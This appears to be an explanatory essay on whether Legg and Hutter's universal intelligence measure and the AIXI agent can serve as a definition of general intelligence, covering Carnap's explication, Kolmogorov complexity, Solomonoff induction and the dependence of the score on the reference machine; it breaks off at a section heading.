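# Formal Definitions of General Intelligence and Human Intelligence: Whether a Defined Agent Model Can Stand In for an Account of Intelligence

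## What is in dispute, and what should a definition of intelligence do?

General intelligence is the capacity to cope with many kinds of problem, including unfamiliar ones. Psychologists have tried to define and measure it in people for more than a century, and computer scientists have tried to build it in machines since the 1950s. Neither group has agreed on what it is. Any claim about how intelligent a machine is needs a standard, and most of the argument concerns two candidates, human intelligence and a mathematical definition that applies to any system.

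The mathematical standard comes from *Universal Intelligence* (2007), in which the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter published an equation that scores any system by its success across a vast range of situations. They wrote that it "formally captures the concept of machine intelligence in the broadest reasonable sense". Hutter went further in *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009), where he called AIXI, the idealised agent that gets the highest score, the first complete theory of AI and a "gold standard" for practical programs. He compared it with quantum electrodynamics, which he described as a complete theory of all chemical processes. He also conceded that the theory of AIXI still lacked a convincing notion of what it means for such an agent to be optimal.

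The human standard is older. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, two founders of AI research, wrote in 1976 that by general intelligent action they meant "the same scope of intelligence as we see in human action". The term artificial general intelligence (AGI) still usually means AI that matches a human across most cognitive tasks. But Ben Goertzel, an early champion of AGI research, told George Musser for *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* (2026) that "the human level is an arbitrary point". Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google told Musser that generality and level are separate dimensions. A pocket calculator is superhuman at a narrow task, while the first large language models were general but barely articulate. If so, "human-level" conflates how many things a system can do with how well it does them.

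### Definition, measure, test and account

Arguments about intelligence often mix up four things that are easy to keep apart in the case of temperature. A definition fixes what the word "temperature" applies to. A measure assigns numbers to temperature, such as 25 degrees. A practical test is a procedure for finding the number in a given case, such as putting a thermometer in water. An explanatory account gives the reason water has a temperature, which is that its molecules move, and they move faster when the water is hotter. These four can be developed at different times. Instrument makers sold thermometers long before physicists explained temperature by the motion of molecules.

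Legg and Hutter's equation is both a definition and a measure of intelligence, but it is not a practical test because it contains a quantity that no computer can calculate. In their comparison of eleven proposals, they classed the equation as a definition and Alan Turing's imitation game, in which a machine tries to pass for a person in typed conversation, as a test. They did not offer the equation as an account of how intelligence works. They treat intelligence as the effect of whatever capacities a system has, and they accept that a machine that looked up its answers in an absurdly large table would qualify if it succeeded widely enough. However, Hutter's phrase "complete theory" gives readers reason to expect an account of how intelligence works, and critics may fairly hold him to that.

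In 1923, the psychologist Edwin Boring defined intelligence as what intelligence tests measure. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, points out that this definition excludes animals, infants and people who cannot read the questions. Boring admitted that his definition was narrow but accepted this for the sake of a rigorous starting point.

How strong an objection is depends on which of the four it is aimed at. Nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's equation, which is a strong objection to it as a test but a very weak one to it as a definition. The look-up table is a serious problem for anyone who wants an explanation, but not for a measure of success.

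### The precedent of the Turing machine

People who hope for a formal definition of intelligence can point to an earlier success, the formalization of "effective" methods. In the early 1930s mathematicians used this term for methods that a person could carry out by rote, but they had no exact definition of it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *The Church-Turing Thesis* describes the informal notion with four conditions: the method consists of a finite number of exact instructions, it yields the result in a finite number of steps if followed without error, a person could in principle carry it out with only paper and pencil, and it demands no insight or ingenuity. The last condition was the problem, because nobody had stated exactly what counts as insight.

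In 1936 Turing replaced the informal notion with a machine. He started from the clerks, then called computers, who calculated for a living. A clerk can take in only a limited number of squares on the paper at once, can distinguish only a limited number of symbols, and alters one square at a time. The symbols in view and the clerk's state of mind determine the next move, and the number of relevant states of mind is finite. A Turing machine works within the same limits, reading and writing symbols on a tape divided into squares, step by step, according to a finite table of rules. Turing argued that such a machine could do the work of any human computer. He also described a universal machine, which can run the program of any other Turing machine and is the basic idea behind the general-purpose computer.

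The exact version was immediately useful. The mathematician David Hilbert had asked whether an effective method could decide whether any given formula in a basic system of logic is provable. Turing proved that none of his machines could do this, so if his machines cover every effective method, no such method exists. Nobody could have proved this using only the informal idea of an effective method.

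Logicians needed more than exactness to accept the definition. Alonzo Church had reached the same negative result a few months earlier with a different formalism, built on repeated substitution, and had proposed to define effective calculability by it. Kurt Gödel regarded that proposal as "thoroughly unsatisfactory", and only Turing's analysis seems to have convinced him. The definition gained further support because every effectively calculable function that anyone investigated turned out to be computable by a Turing machine. Known methods of building new calculable functions from old ones also had counterparts for building new machines. Above all, many independent attempts at an exact definition picked out the same class of functions. Gödel said in 1946 that Turing's concept had given "an absolute definition of an interesting epistemological notion", one that does not depend on the formalism.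 The logician Emil Post, however, objected to Church's use of the word "definition". He thought Church had a working hypothesis, and that presenting it as a definition "blinds us to the need of its continual verification".

Post's warning applies with more force to intelligence, where definitions have not converged. In 2009 Hutter wrote that it would be natural to compare AIXI with alternatives, if there were any. Many definitions of general intelligence have appeared since, and they do not agree. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (Aguilera Briones, 2026) compares three of the most cited. Google DeepMind's scheme grades systems by the depth and breadth of their performance. A proposal with thirty-three authors takes the cognitive versatility of a well-educated adult as the standard. The AI researcher François Chollet defines intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills.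 Aguilera Briones concludes that these are three different quantities, not three estimates of one. Turing also had an easier subject, because rote calculation was a bounded activity with plenty of undisputed examples, whereas people disagree over whether a chess program or an ant colony is intelligent.

### Explication and its four criteria

In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), the philosopher Rudolf Carnap called this kind of replacement explication and set out rules for it. Explication replaces a vague concept, the explicandum, with a more exact one, the explicatum. In *Explication as a Three-Step Procedure*, De Benedetto (2021) interprets the history of computability as a case of explication. He adds an intermediate step to Carnap's account because Turing and the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov had analysed the informal notion of computability in two different ways.

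Carnap set four requirements for an explicatum. It should be similar enough to the old concept to replace it in most cases, though he allowed "considerable differences". For example, everyday speech once counted whales as fish, but zoologists adopted a concept that excludes them, and biology benefited. The explicatum should also be exact, with rules of use that connect it to other scientific concepts. It should be fruitful, which for Carnap meant useful for stating many general laws or theorems. Finally, and least importantly, it should be as simple as the other three requirements permit.

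All four criteria are matters of degree, and they can conflict. Chen gives the deliberately silly example of defining intelligence as the time someone needs to run 100 metres, which is exact and simple but fails badly on similarity. Fruitfulness is harder to judge in advance. Temperature appears in many laws of physics, and Carnap generally expected numerical concepts to be more fruitful than classifications. But he also recalled psychologists who defined a quantity by describing a test exactly, found no laws connecting it with anything else, and dropped it. Any intelligence score could likewise be exact without being fruitful.

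The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's supplement *Methodology* explains that, on this approach, there is no fact about which explicatum is correct, only about which one serves a given purpose better. The philosopher Peter Strawson objected that to swap a concept for a tidier one is "to change the subject". Carnap replied that many philosophical problems arise from the vagueness of ordinary words, so nothing of value is lost when a precise substitute makes such a problem disappear. His reply works better for some purposes than for others. An engineer who needs a target can accept a substitute, but someone who wants to know whether a machine has the quality they admire in a clever friend still has no answer if the substitute leaves that quality out.

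Carnap came to think that the word "probability" covered two concepts, the degree to which evidence supports a hypothesis and the long-run frequency of an event, and that no broader concept could include both. The same may also be true of "intelligence". Legg and Hutter themselves remark that psychologists use the word both for flexible problem-solving and for accumulated knowledge.

In *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the computer scientist Pei Wang applies the four criteria to AI. Wang distinguishes a dictionary definition, which records how people use a word, from a working definition, which states how a researcher intends to use it. The criteria are for working definitions. To satisfy similarity, the definition must fit an ordinary human being and leave room for animals and machines, but not be so broad that a program for sorting lists counts as intelligent. Exactness rules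 out definitions in terms of "mind" or "thinking", because those words are no clearer than "intelligence". Mathematics can make a definition more exact, but people may still dispute how to apply it, as they do with the axioms of probability. For Wang, a fruitful definition gives research a goal and specifies which features of the human mind to reproduce and which to ignore. A simple definition is easier to use. When the criteria conflict, each researcher makes a subjective judgment about how to weigh them.

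Wang also sorts existing definitions of AI by what they take from the human case. Some researchers want to copy the structure of the brain, while others want to reproduce human behaviour, solve hard problems, carry out functions such as learning and planning, or find a general principle of rational choice. Wang argues that these are different goals, because progress towards one need not be progress towards another. Legg and Hutter belong to the last group. Wang calls the exactness and simplicity of their definition "admirable" but says it has problems with similarity and fruitfulness. He is not a neutral judge, because he defends a rival definition built on adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources. But he is right about where the disagreement lies, since few people complain that Legg and Hutter's equation is vague.

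### Where the Legg-Hutter definition came from

Legg and Hutter gathered about seventy definitions of intelligence in an online collection, and in *Universal Intelligence* they based their own on ten from experts on human intelligence. One of the ten is "The capacity to learn or to profit by experience". Another, from the psychologist Robert Sternberg, is skill in achieving whatever you want in life within your own culture. Legg and Hutter noticed that these definitions describe an individual dealing with something outside itself. Profit and success imply a goal, though not any particular goal. The emphasis on learning and adaptation implies surroundings that the individual does not fully know beforehand. They therefore proposed an informal definition, on which an agent is intelligent to the extent that it can "achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

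Legg and Hutter say that they picked ten definitions that take a similar perspective, and they deal with less convenient ones afterwards. A statement signed by 52 experts, for example, lists reasoning, planning, abstract thought and learning from experience. Legg and Hutter reply that such abilities help an agent reach its goals and are therefore already implicit in their informal definition. They set aside Lewis Terman's "ability to carry on abstract thinking" because, they argue, it only moves the problem to another undefined term. So their definition plausibly resembles one large family of expert views, those that judge intelligence by success. It less clearly matches the views of people who think that how a system reaches its answers matters too.

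The nouns in the definition have technical meanings. An agent is anything that receives observations and chooses actions in return, whether a person, a dog or a program. The environment is whatever the agent interacts with. Reward is a number that the environment returns, and the agent's goal is to maximise its total over time. An agent's policy is the rule by which it chooses its next action from its history so far. Legg and Hutter preferred reward to built-in goals, which would tie each agent to one task, and to spoken instructions, which would require language. Dog trainers similarly use food, since dogs mostly lack language.

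Their own illustration is a guessing game. Each round, someone tosses two 50-cent coins and the player guesses how many will land heads, winning both coins if the guess is right and nothing otherwise. The player is the agent, and the system that tosses the coins and pays out is the environment. The way the coins land is the observation, and the dollar is the reward. If the coins are fair, the policy of always guessing one head wins half the rounds, while either of the other guesses wins a quarter. A better policy keeps count and changes its guess when the coins look biased. It gains little with fair coins but works in many more versions of the game, which is the kind of breadth meant by "a wide range of environments". In the formal 2007 definition, each environment is a program that a Turing machine could run, so the definition of intelligence builds on the 1936 analysis of computation.

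### Whether any definition can settle the matter

Aguilera Briones doubts that work of this kind will end the argument, citing the philosopher W. B. Gallie's account of "essentially contested concepts" in politics, art and morality. Competent speakers disagree endlessly about these concepts because applying such a word to something is partly a way of praising it. "Intelligence" fits this description in several ways. It is a compliment, it has many components, new cases can change its use, and the rival parties know that others use it differently. Aguilera Briones leaves open whether it meets all of Gallie's conditions, in particular whether the parties agree on a model case, and predicts only that more evidence about what machines can do will not by itself end the dispute.

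Long disagreement is weak support for that prediction, since a young science would show it too. Better evidence is the reaction in 2023, when a research team reported "sparks" of general intelligence in an early frontier model. According to Aguilera Briones, people largely agreed about what the model had done but disagreed about whether it counted as general intelligence.

Definitions can still be useful. Wang agrees that no working definition of AI is the correct one, but holds that some are better than others. Carnap's method doesn't require consensus. Zoologists could exclude whales from their definition of fish while other people went on calling whales fish. Aguilera Briones relies on Carnap and asks what a concept of AGI would have to do, rather than what the term really means.

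The reply has a limit. Colleagues can ignore a researcher's working definition if they find it useless, but a regulator, or the parties to a contract that depends on the arrival of AGI, may impose a definition on people who had no part in choosing it. In these cases, Aguilera Briones asks who wrote the definition, who gains from it and who may revise it. If a company profits when its product crosses a threshold the company drafted, that threshold could be exact and still be a poor public standard.

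## How does the formal definition of intelligence work?

The informal definition, an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, does not specify how to combine results from different environments into one number. The environments cannot all have the same positive weight, because there are infinitely many of them and the weights would add up to infinity. Legg and Hutter chose to give simpler environments more weight. They took the weights from a theory of prediction that Ray Solomonoff developed in the 1960s, which depends on an exact measure of simplicity.

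### Kolmogorov complexity

One object is simpler than another if it has a shorter description. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) compares two numbers, each a thousand digits long. One is a thousand 9s in a row, and that phrase describes it completely. The other has random digits, so its shortest complete description is the number itself.

Kolmogorov made this exact by using programs as descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object $x$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it:

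$$K(x) = \min_{p}\{\ell(p) : U(p) = x\}$$

Here $p$ is a program, $\ell(p)$ is its length, and $U$ is the reference machine, the universal Turing machine that runs $p$. The reference machine is in effect a programming language, and switching to another one changes $K$ by at most the length of a program that translates between the two.

Most objects are not simple. There are far fewer short programs than long strings of bits, so fewer than one string in a thousand has a program more than ten bits shorter than itself. $K$, the length of the shortest program for a string, also cannot be calculated in general. Finding the shortest program would require ruling out every shorter candidate, but some candidates run forever, and no general method can identify all of those. A search can therefore find shorter programs without ever confirming that one is the shortest.

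Environments have a Kolmogorov complexity too, since each one is a program. They can still involve chance, because the program only has to give the probability of each outcome. A very short program can specify that heads and tails are equally likely on each toss, even though no short program prints the results of a million real coin tosses.

### The universal prior

Occam's razor is the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence. Suppose your watch shows one o'clock. It may be right, it may be two hours slow, or a friend may have set it three hours fast. The ancient Greek philosopher Epicurus advised keeping every theory that fits the evidence, but if you believed all these theories equally, the watch would be useless. Occam's razor gives you a reason to trust it. IQ tests rely on the same principle. Asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8, almost everyone answers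 10, although the formula $2k^4 - 20k^3 + 70k^2 - 98k + 48$ produces the same four numbers and then 58.

Solomonoff combined the two principles. If you write a program by tossing a coin for each bit, the chance of getting a particular 3-bit program is 1 in 8, and the chance of getting a particular 10-bit program is 1 in 1,024, because each extra bit halves the probability. In *Machine Super Intelligence*, a doctoral thesis that Hutter supervised, Legg (2008) compares a program that prints an endless row of 1s with one that prints the digits of π. The π program would be at least ten times as long, so coin tosses are far less likely to produce it.

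The universal prior gives each hypothesis $\mu$ the starting weight $2^{-K(\mu)}$. Every computable hypothesis gets some weight, as Epicurus advised, and simpler ones get more. The weights add up to at most 1 because the theory uses only programming languages in which no complete program is the beginning of another.

### Solomonoff induction and its error bound

Solomonoff induction starts from the universal prior and revises it with Bayes' rule, which updates probabilities on new evidence. Legg illustrates the method with a smaller problem. A coin may have two heads, two tails or one of each, and each possibility starts with a probability of one third. The coin then lands heads four times in a row, which rules out two tails. A two-headed coin would always give this result, while a fair coin would give it one time in 16, so the probabilities are now 16/17 for two heads and 1/17 for a fair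 coin. Averaging the two coins' forecasts, weighted by these probabilities, gives a 33/34 chance that the next toss will be heads. Solomonoff induction applies the same method to all computable hypotheses, with the universal prior as their starting probabilities.

In 1978 Solomonoff proved that this predictor makes only a limited amount of error, however long it runs. Suppose a process $\mu$ generates a sequence of bits. At each step, take the difference between the predictor's probability for the next bit and the true probability, and square it. If $S_t$ is the expected size of this squared error at step $t$, then

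$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} S_t \le \frac{\ln 2}{2}\,K(\mu)$$

The factor in front of $K(\mu)$ is about 0.35, so for a process with a complexity of 100 bits, the squared errors add up to at most about 35 over an infinite sequence. An error of 0.1 in the probability adds 0.01 to the total, so the predictor can be expected to make errors of that size or larger no more than about 3,500 times. For a sequence that involves no chance, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) also bounds the number of wrong guesses at about 1.4 times the length of a program that generates the sequence.

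The proof relies on the true process being one of the hypotheses in the mixture. The mixture therefore gives any sequence at least $2^{-K(\mu)}$ times the probability that the true process gives it, which limits the total prediction error. With other priors, the limit is proportional to $\ln(1/w)$, where $w$ is the initial weight of the true process, so a bad prior delays learning but does not prevent it unless the true process has no weight.

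This guarantee is impressive, but it assumes that the process is computable and is of little use for short sequences. For example, a limit of 140 mistakes doesn't help someone making only 50 predictions. *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* accordingly presents Solomonoff's theorem as the justification for using the method on "long sequences of low complexity".

### AIXI's rule for choosing actions

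Solomonoff's predictor only watches, whereas a chess player has to make moves that affect what happens next. In the late 1990s Hutter extended the theory to agents that act. He began with an ideal agent that knows its environment exactly. Such an agent can work through every possible future and choose the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter then replaced the known environment with a mixture of all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, and called the resulting agent AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives its rule in one line:

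$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} (r_k + \cdots + r_m) \sum_{q\,:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| $k$ | the current cycle, in which the agent acts and then receives an observation and a reward |
| $m$ | the last cycle of the agent's life |
| $a_k$, $o_k$, $r_k$ | the action, observation and reward in cycle $k$ |
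| $q$ | a program that might be the environment |
| $U$ | the reference machine, which runs $q$ on the agent's actions |
| $\ell(q)$ | the length of $q$ in bits |
| $\sum$ | add up over all the possibilities written underneath |
| $\max$ | take the value of the best action |
| $\arg\max$ | pick out the best action itself |

The formula is easier to read from right to left. The last sum adds the weights of all programs that would respond to the agent's actions with a particular series of observations and rewards. This series includes everything the agent has already received, so programs that contradict its experience are excluded, which is how AIXI learns. The expression in brackets is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life. The remaining sums average over what the environment might do, and the maxima between them represent the assumption that the agent will choose the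 best action at every later step.

For example, suppose AIXI has one cycle left and only two programs fit its experience, one 3 bits long and the other 5 bits. Under the 3-bit program, pressing the left button gives a reward of 0.5 and pressing the right gives nothing. Under the 5-bit program, left gives nothing and right gives 1. The programs have weights of 1/8 and 1/32, so the left button is worth 1/8 × 0.5, or about 0.06, and the right button is worth 1/32 × 1, or about 0.03. AIXI therefore presses the left button, even though the right one has the larger possible reward.

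Hutter proved that no other agent does at least as well as AIXI in every environment and better in some. He also proved that if any agent can eventually learn to behave optimally throughout some class of environments, a version of AIXI designed for that class will too. But AIXI has no general guarantee of learning fast. Legg describes an environment with many buttons, only one of which gives a reward. With 1,024 buttons, 10 bits are enough to specify the right one, but an agent has to try them one at a time and will press about 500 wrong ones on average. In another example, the agent must choose between two unmarked doors, one leading to plentiful rewards and the other to none, and can never go back. No agent can be sure of choosing correctly without inside information. Such examples make it hard to say what "optimal" should mean for a general agent, a problem Hutter acknowledged in 2009.

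### The universal intelligence score

AIXI's rule says what an ideal agent would do. To score any other agent, Legg and Hutter used the same weights to average its success:

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

Here $\pi$ is the agent's policy and $\Upsilon$ (upsilon) is its score. $E$ is the set of all computable environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1, and $\mu$ is one of these environments. $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in $\mu$. The formula multiplies this reward by the environment's weight and adds up the results for all environments in $E$.

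Which of two agents has earned more reward can depend on when they are compared. Legg imagines one agent that earns 0.5 in every cycle and another that explores for 90 cycles, earning 0.1 on average, and then earns 1 in every cycle. After 100 cycles the steady agent is ahead by 50 to 19, but after 1,000 cycles the explorer is ahead by 919 to 500. Researchers usually deal with this by discounting later rewards at a fixed rate. However, this rate determines how far ahead it is worth planning, and a horizon long enough for noughts and crosses is too short for chess. Legg and Hutter did not want their definition to depend on such a setting, so they limited the total reward instead, which lets each environment determine how much early and late success are worth.

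An environment's weight depends on its complexity, not its difficulty. An extremely complex environment is easy if it gives the maximum reward whatever the agent does. In Legg and Hutter's view, a problem is hard when even its simplest good solution is complex. They still weighted environments by complexity because they wanted agents that apply Occam's razor to do better on average. In his thesis, Legg conceded that weighting by the complexity of the solution "may have some merit".

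AIXI gets the highest possible score because it chooses its actions to maximize expected reward in a mixture of environments, and the score is the expected reward in that same mixture. AIXI's top score therefore does not independently confirm that either AIXI or the score captures intelligence. Hutter had already devised AIXI and a ranking of agents with AIXI at the top, and the score comes from that ranking.

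To illustrate the formula, suppose there are only three environments, with complexities of 3, 5 and 10 bits. A generalist scores 0.6 in each, while a specialist scores 1 in the most complex and 0 in the other two.

| Environment | Weight | Generalist's reward × weight | Specialist's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 bits | 0.125 | 0.075 | 0 |
| 5 bits | 0.031 | 0.019 | 0 |
| 10 bits | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0.001 |
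| **Score** | | **about 0.094** | **about 0.001** |

The generalist's score is almost a hundred times as high, which fits the idea that general intelligence requires breadth, but about four fifths of that score comes from the 3-bit environment. A different specialist that earned 1 in that environment and nothing elsewhere would score 0.125 and beat the generalist. The full sum includes infinitely many environments, so a single one need not matter this much, but Legg and Hutter acknowledge that short programs contribute by far the most. The formula therefore favours success in simple environments at least as much as it favours breadth.

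### From the random agent to the playground slide

Since nobody can calculate the score exactly, Legg and Hutter compared some simple agents by reasoning about them. An agent that acts at random scores low but above zero, because some environments reward any action. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, does extremely well in a chess environment, but that environment has a small weight and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very basic learning program that keeps a table of what it observed, what it did and what reward followed. Nine times out of ten, this program takes the action that has brought the best rewards after the current observation, and otherwise it acts at random. It would play chess very badly, but it can exploit simple patterns in a huge number of environments.

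The table-learner has obvious weaknesses. In one environment, the agent can go up or down and is rewarded only when its action differs from the previous one. The best policy is to alternate, but the table-learner cannot discover this because its table does not include its own previous action. An agent that keeps track of the last two cycles can learn to alternate.

Another environment is a playground slide. In cycle $k$, an agent at the bottom can rest for a small reward of $2^{-k-4}$ or climb for no reward. If it climbs, it slides down in the next cycle and gets more than five times the total reward it would get by resting in both cycles. An agent that considers only its next reward will nearly always rest, even if it has a good memory, while one that looks two rewards ahead will climb. Legg and Hutter conclude that better memory and better planning each raise the score, as they should.

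These rankings are plausible, but Legg and Hutter did not prove them rigorously. They argue that an agent with a longer memory can learn everything that one with a shorter memory can, and more. But its larger table also takes longer to fill. Because the total reward in each environment is limited, most of it must come within some finite period, and a slow learner may miss it. The examples are also easy cases, which almost any sensible measure would rank in the same order. Legg and Hutter did not know how a human would compare with existing learning programs.

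### The argument that the score measures intelligence

Legg and Hutter's main argument for the validity of their definition starts from an informal definition, which they derive from what experts have said about intelligence and then translate piece by piece into mathematics. They argue that if the informal definition is reasonable and the translation is faithful, the formula defines something that deserves the name "intelligence". Critics can object to several parts of this argument.

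One problem is the choice of experts, because some of those left out seem to disagree. The psychologist Herbert Woodrow defined intelligence as "the capacity to acquire capacity". By this standard, a child who learns quickly might be more intelligent than a knowledgeable adult. Legg and Hutter reply that the disagreement is about how much time the agent has, and that intelligence is the ability to adapt as quickly as the problem allows. But their formula measures only reward, so an agent with useful knowledge built in will outscore an equally good learner without it, even though Woodrow's definition would rate the two as equally intelligent.

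The translation of goals into rewards is also open to question. In the formula, the environment determines what counts as success, and the agent only has to pursue it. Legg and Hutter allow that an agent with no goal might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but point out that nobody could observe its intelligence, which would have no practical consequences. This is a good answer for aimless agents, but it does not address the more common view that intelligent people are partly distinguished by the goals they choose.

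The formula also turns "a wide range of environments" into all computable environments with limited reward. Legg and Hutter had good reasons to exclude incomputable environments, since no computer could run a test in one and most would have too little structure for an agent to learn anything. It is less clear why they should include every computable environment. Sternberg, one of their ten experts, was talking about success in life within a person's own culture, and there is no sign that he meant such a wide range.

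The weights are the hardest part to justify, because none of the ten expert definitions specifies how much each environment should count. Legg and Hutter appeal to Occam's razor and illustrate it with a game. A questioner lays out twenty ten-dollar notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. The player gets the note for saying yes and loses it for saying no. By the thirteenth note any intelligent player will say yes, without knowing that the questioner will shoot anyone who says yes to that one. A less intelligent player who hasn't noticed the pattern might say no and survive. Legg and Hutter conclude that intelligence means choosing what is most likely to succeed on the available evidence, and that a measure should therefore reward good use of Occam's razor on average.

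The game supports the idea of judging agents by expected success rather than luck. But Occam's razor is a principle about what to believe, and it does not show that success in a simple environment matters more than success in a complex one. According to the "no free lunch" theorems of the computer scientist David Wolpert and a colleague, no method outperforms any other on average when all possible problems are weighted equally. Some critics have cited these theorems to argue that universal intelligence is impossible. Legg and Hutter correctly answer that the theorems do not apply, because their definition weights environments unequally. But that means the ranking of agents depends heavily on the choice of weights, which the expert definitions do not support.

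Legg and Hutter also point to the theorems about AIXI and to the fact that the measure ranks simple agents sensibly. They add that a machine with a very high score would be powerful and useful whether or not anyone called it intelligent. This last claim is the easiest to accept, and it makes the score interesting even to people who reject the argument from expert definitions.

### Can a definition be impossible to compute?

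The score contains Kolmogorov complexity, so nobody can calculate it. Legg and Hutter defend it as a definition by comparing intelligence with randomness. An infinite sequence is random in Per Martin-Löf's sense if it has no significant regularity of any kind. No one can check for every possible regularity, so people run a large set of statistical tests, and a sequence that passes them all may still contain a pattern that the tests don't detect.

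Legg and Hutter think it is better to define a concept as well as possible and then look for better ways of testing for it than to define it by a particular set of tests. If a random sequence were defined as one that passes certain tests, someone could construct a perfectly regular sequence that passes them, and it would count as random. Similarly, they point out that a collection of special-purpose programs for number sequences, shape patterns and verbal analogies might get a respectable IQ score and be almost useless for anything else.

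The comparison shows that an incomputable definition can be legitimate and useful, but not that Legg and Hutter's definition is right. Two different ideas lead to the same definition of randomness, because a sequence has no significant regularity exactly when no program can compress it significantly. Agreement of this kind also helped persuade logicians that Turing had correctly defined computation. Legg and Hutter's intelligence score lacks this support, since it agrees with AIXI only because they derived it from the same theory.

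### How Legg and Hutter use the score now

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose co-authors include Legg and Hutter, considers what might follow human-level AI. It uses the score to describe a continuum of intelligence. AGI is at about the level of the median human. Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is well beyond that and outperforms large groups of human experts in virtually every field. The report illustrates this level with tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts working on a single problem for ten years with the technology of 2010. AIXI is the endpoint of the continuum, which real systems can approach but never reach.

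They call their use of the score "not literal". They do not calculate a score for AGI or ASI, and define both by comparison with people. They use the score only to support the assumption that intelligence comes in degrees and continues far above the human level, so that they can discuss the path from AGI to ASI without fixing exact thresholds. This use is much more modest than what Legg and Hutter proposed in 2007. Legg and Hutter presented the score as a way to compare any two agents directly and described it as "in no way anthropocentric".

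Genewein and colleagues also say that the fair comparison is between AIXI and the whole method for building and training a large language model, judged by total success over a lifetime of learning. A trained model has already learned from an enormous amount of text, while AIXI starts with essentially no knowledge of the world. Hutter remarked in 2012 that a robot controlled by AIXI would need a teacher at first, or it would run out of battery. Anyone who wants to compare a trained model with AIXI should first give AIXI the same training data. Even then, a more specialised method might do better on a particular set of benchmarks, because AIXI's advantage is guaranteed only when the range of tasks is broad enough.

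Finally, Genewein and colleagues consider the objection that the set of all computable tasks is too broad. They accept that one could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest", either by excluding all others or by giving them less weight. In terms of Carnap's criteria, this would make the concept more similar to what people ordinarily mean by intelligence. The serious drawback is that the ranking of agents could then depend entirely on someone's decision about which tasks matter. In the three-environment example, if people care only about the 10-bit environment and exclude the other two, the specialist scores higher than the generalist, even though neither agent has changed.

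Excluding tasks would also remove AIXI from its place at the end of the continuum. As Genewein and colleagues acknowledge, many of its optimality guarantees would no longer hold. AIXI prepares for every computable environment, so an agent that prepared only for the permitted ones could do better. One can construct a new ideal agent for any restricted set, as Legg did in his thesis, but each set would have its own, so there would be no single endpoint. The definition would also become less exact, because "human interest" has no mathematical definition and nobody knows what people will care about in the future.

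Giving other tasks less weight would do less damage. A Solomonoff-style error bound holds for any prior that gives the true environment some weight, so an ideal predictor could still learn about environments that people consider unimportant, only more slowly. But someone would have to choose the weights, and Legg and Hutter used program length in 2007 largely to avoid building the preferences of a particular culture or species into the measure.

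## Does the score depend on an arbitrary choice of programming language?

The universal intelligence score weights each environment by the length of its shortest program, which depends on the programming language. An environment that takes 3 bits to specify in one language may take 8 in another. If different languages produce different rankings of agents, whoever picks the language also decides which agents count as more intelligent, perhaps without realising it.

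### The invariance theorem

Defenders of Kolmogorov complexity usually answer this worry with the invariance theorem. For any two reference machines $U$ and $V$ and any string $s$,

$$K_U(s) \le K_U(V) + K_V(s)$$

Here $K_U(V)$ is the length of the shortest translator, a piece of code that makes $U$ behave exactly like $V$. Putting the translator in front of $V$'s shortest program for $s$ gives a program that produces $s$ on $U$. The shortest program for $s$ on $U$ cannot be longer than this combined program. Since the same translator works for every string, the complexities on the two machines never differ by more than a fixed number of bits.

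The limits on Solomonoff induction's prediction errors are proportional to complexity, so a translator of 1,000 bits adds about 350 to the limit on the total squared error. If the sequence involves no chance, the translator adds about 1,400 to the limit on the number of wrong guesses. These additions stay the same however long the sequence is, so they hardly matter over a billion predictions.

However, a fixed number can be enormous. Müller's *Stationary Algorithmic Probability* gives the example of a string $s$ made by tossing a coin a million times. On an ordinary machine, the chance that a random program prints $s$ is about 1 in $2^{1{,}000{,}000}$. A second machine could be built to print $s$ whenever its program is the single bit 0. If the program starts with 1, this machine ignores that bit and runs the rest as the ordinary machine would. It can still run every program, so the theorem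 applies to it, but a random program on it prints $s$ more than half the time.

Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, explains that for any two fixed machines, the difference in complexity per bit shrinks towards zero as the sequence gets longer. But if you fix the sequence first, you can then choose machines that make the difference as large as you like.

### The same agents in another language

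The intelligence score is like the second case, because the environments stay the same while someone chooses the machine. The choice also affects weights more than lengths, since each extra bit halves an environment's weight. A difference of 100 bits changes the weight by a factor of about $10^{30}$.

In the earlier example, the generalist earned 0.6 in each of the three environments, while the specialist earned 1 in the third and nothing in the others. The generalist scored about 0.094 overall and the specialist about 0.001. On another machine, the same environments might have complexities of 8, 10 and 2 bits instead of 3, 5 and 10.

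| Bits on first machine | Bits on second machine | Weight on second machine | Generalist's reward × weight | Specialist's reward × weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 0.004 | 0.002 | 0 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.001 | 0.0006 | 0 |
| 10 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
| **Score** | | | **about 0.153** | **0.25** |

The specialist now wins, although both agents behave exactly as before.

The invariance theorem guarantees that an agent with a very large lead stays ahead when the machine changes. In this example, the translators must be at least 5 bits long in one direction and 8 in the other. At those lengths, changing machines can divide one agent's score by at most 32 and multiply another's by at most 256, so a lead must exceed 8,192 to 1 to be guaranteed. The generalist's lead was just under 100 to 1. Translators between real programming languages are far longer than 8 bits, so the theorem guarantees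 the result of almost no comparison that anyone would want to make.

### A prior that punishes disobedience

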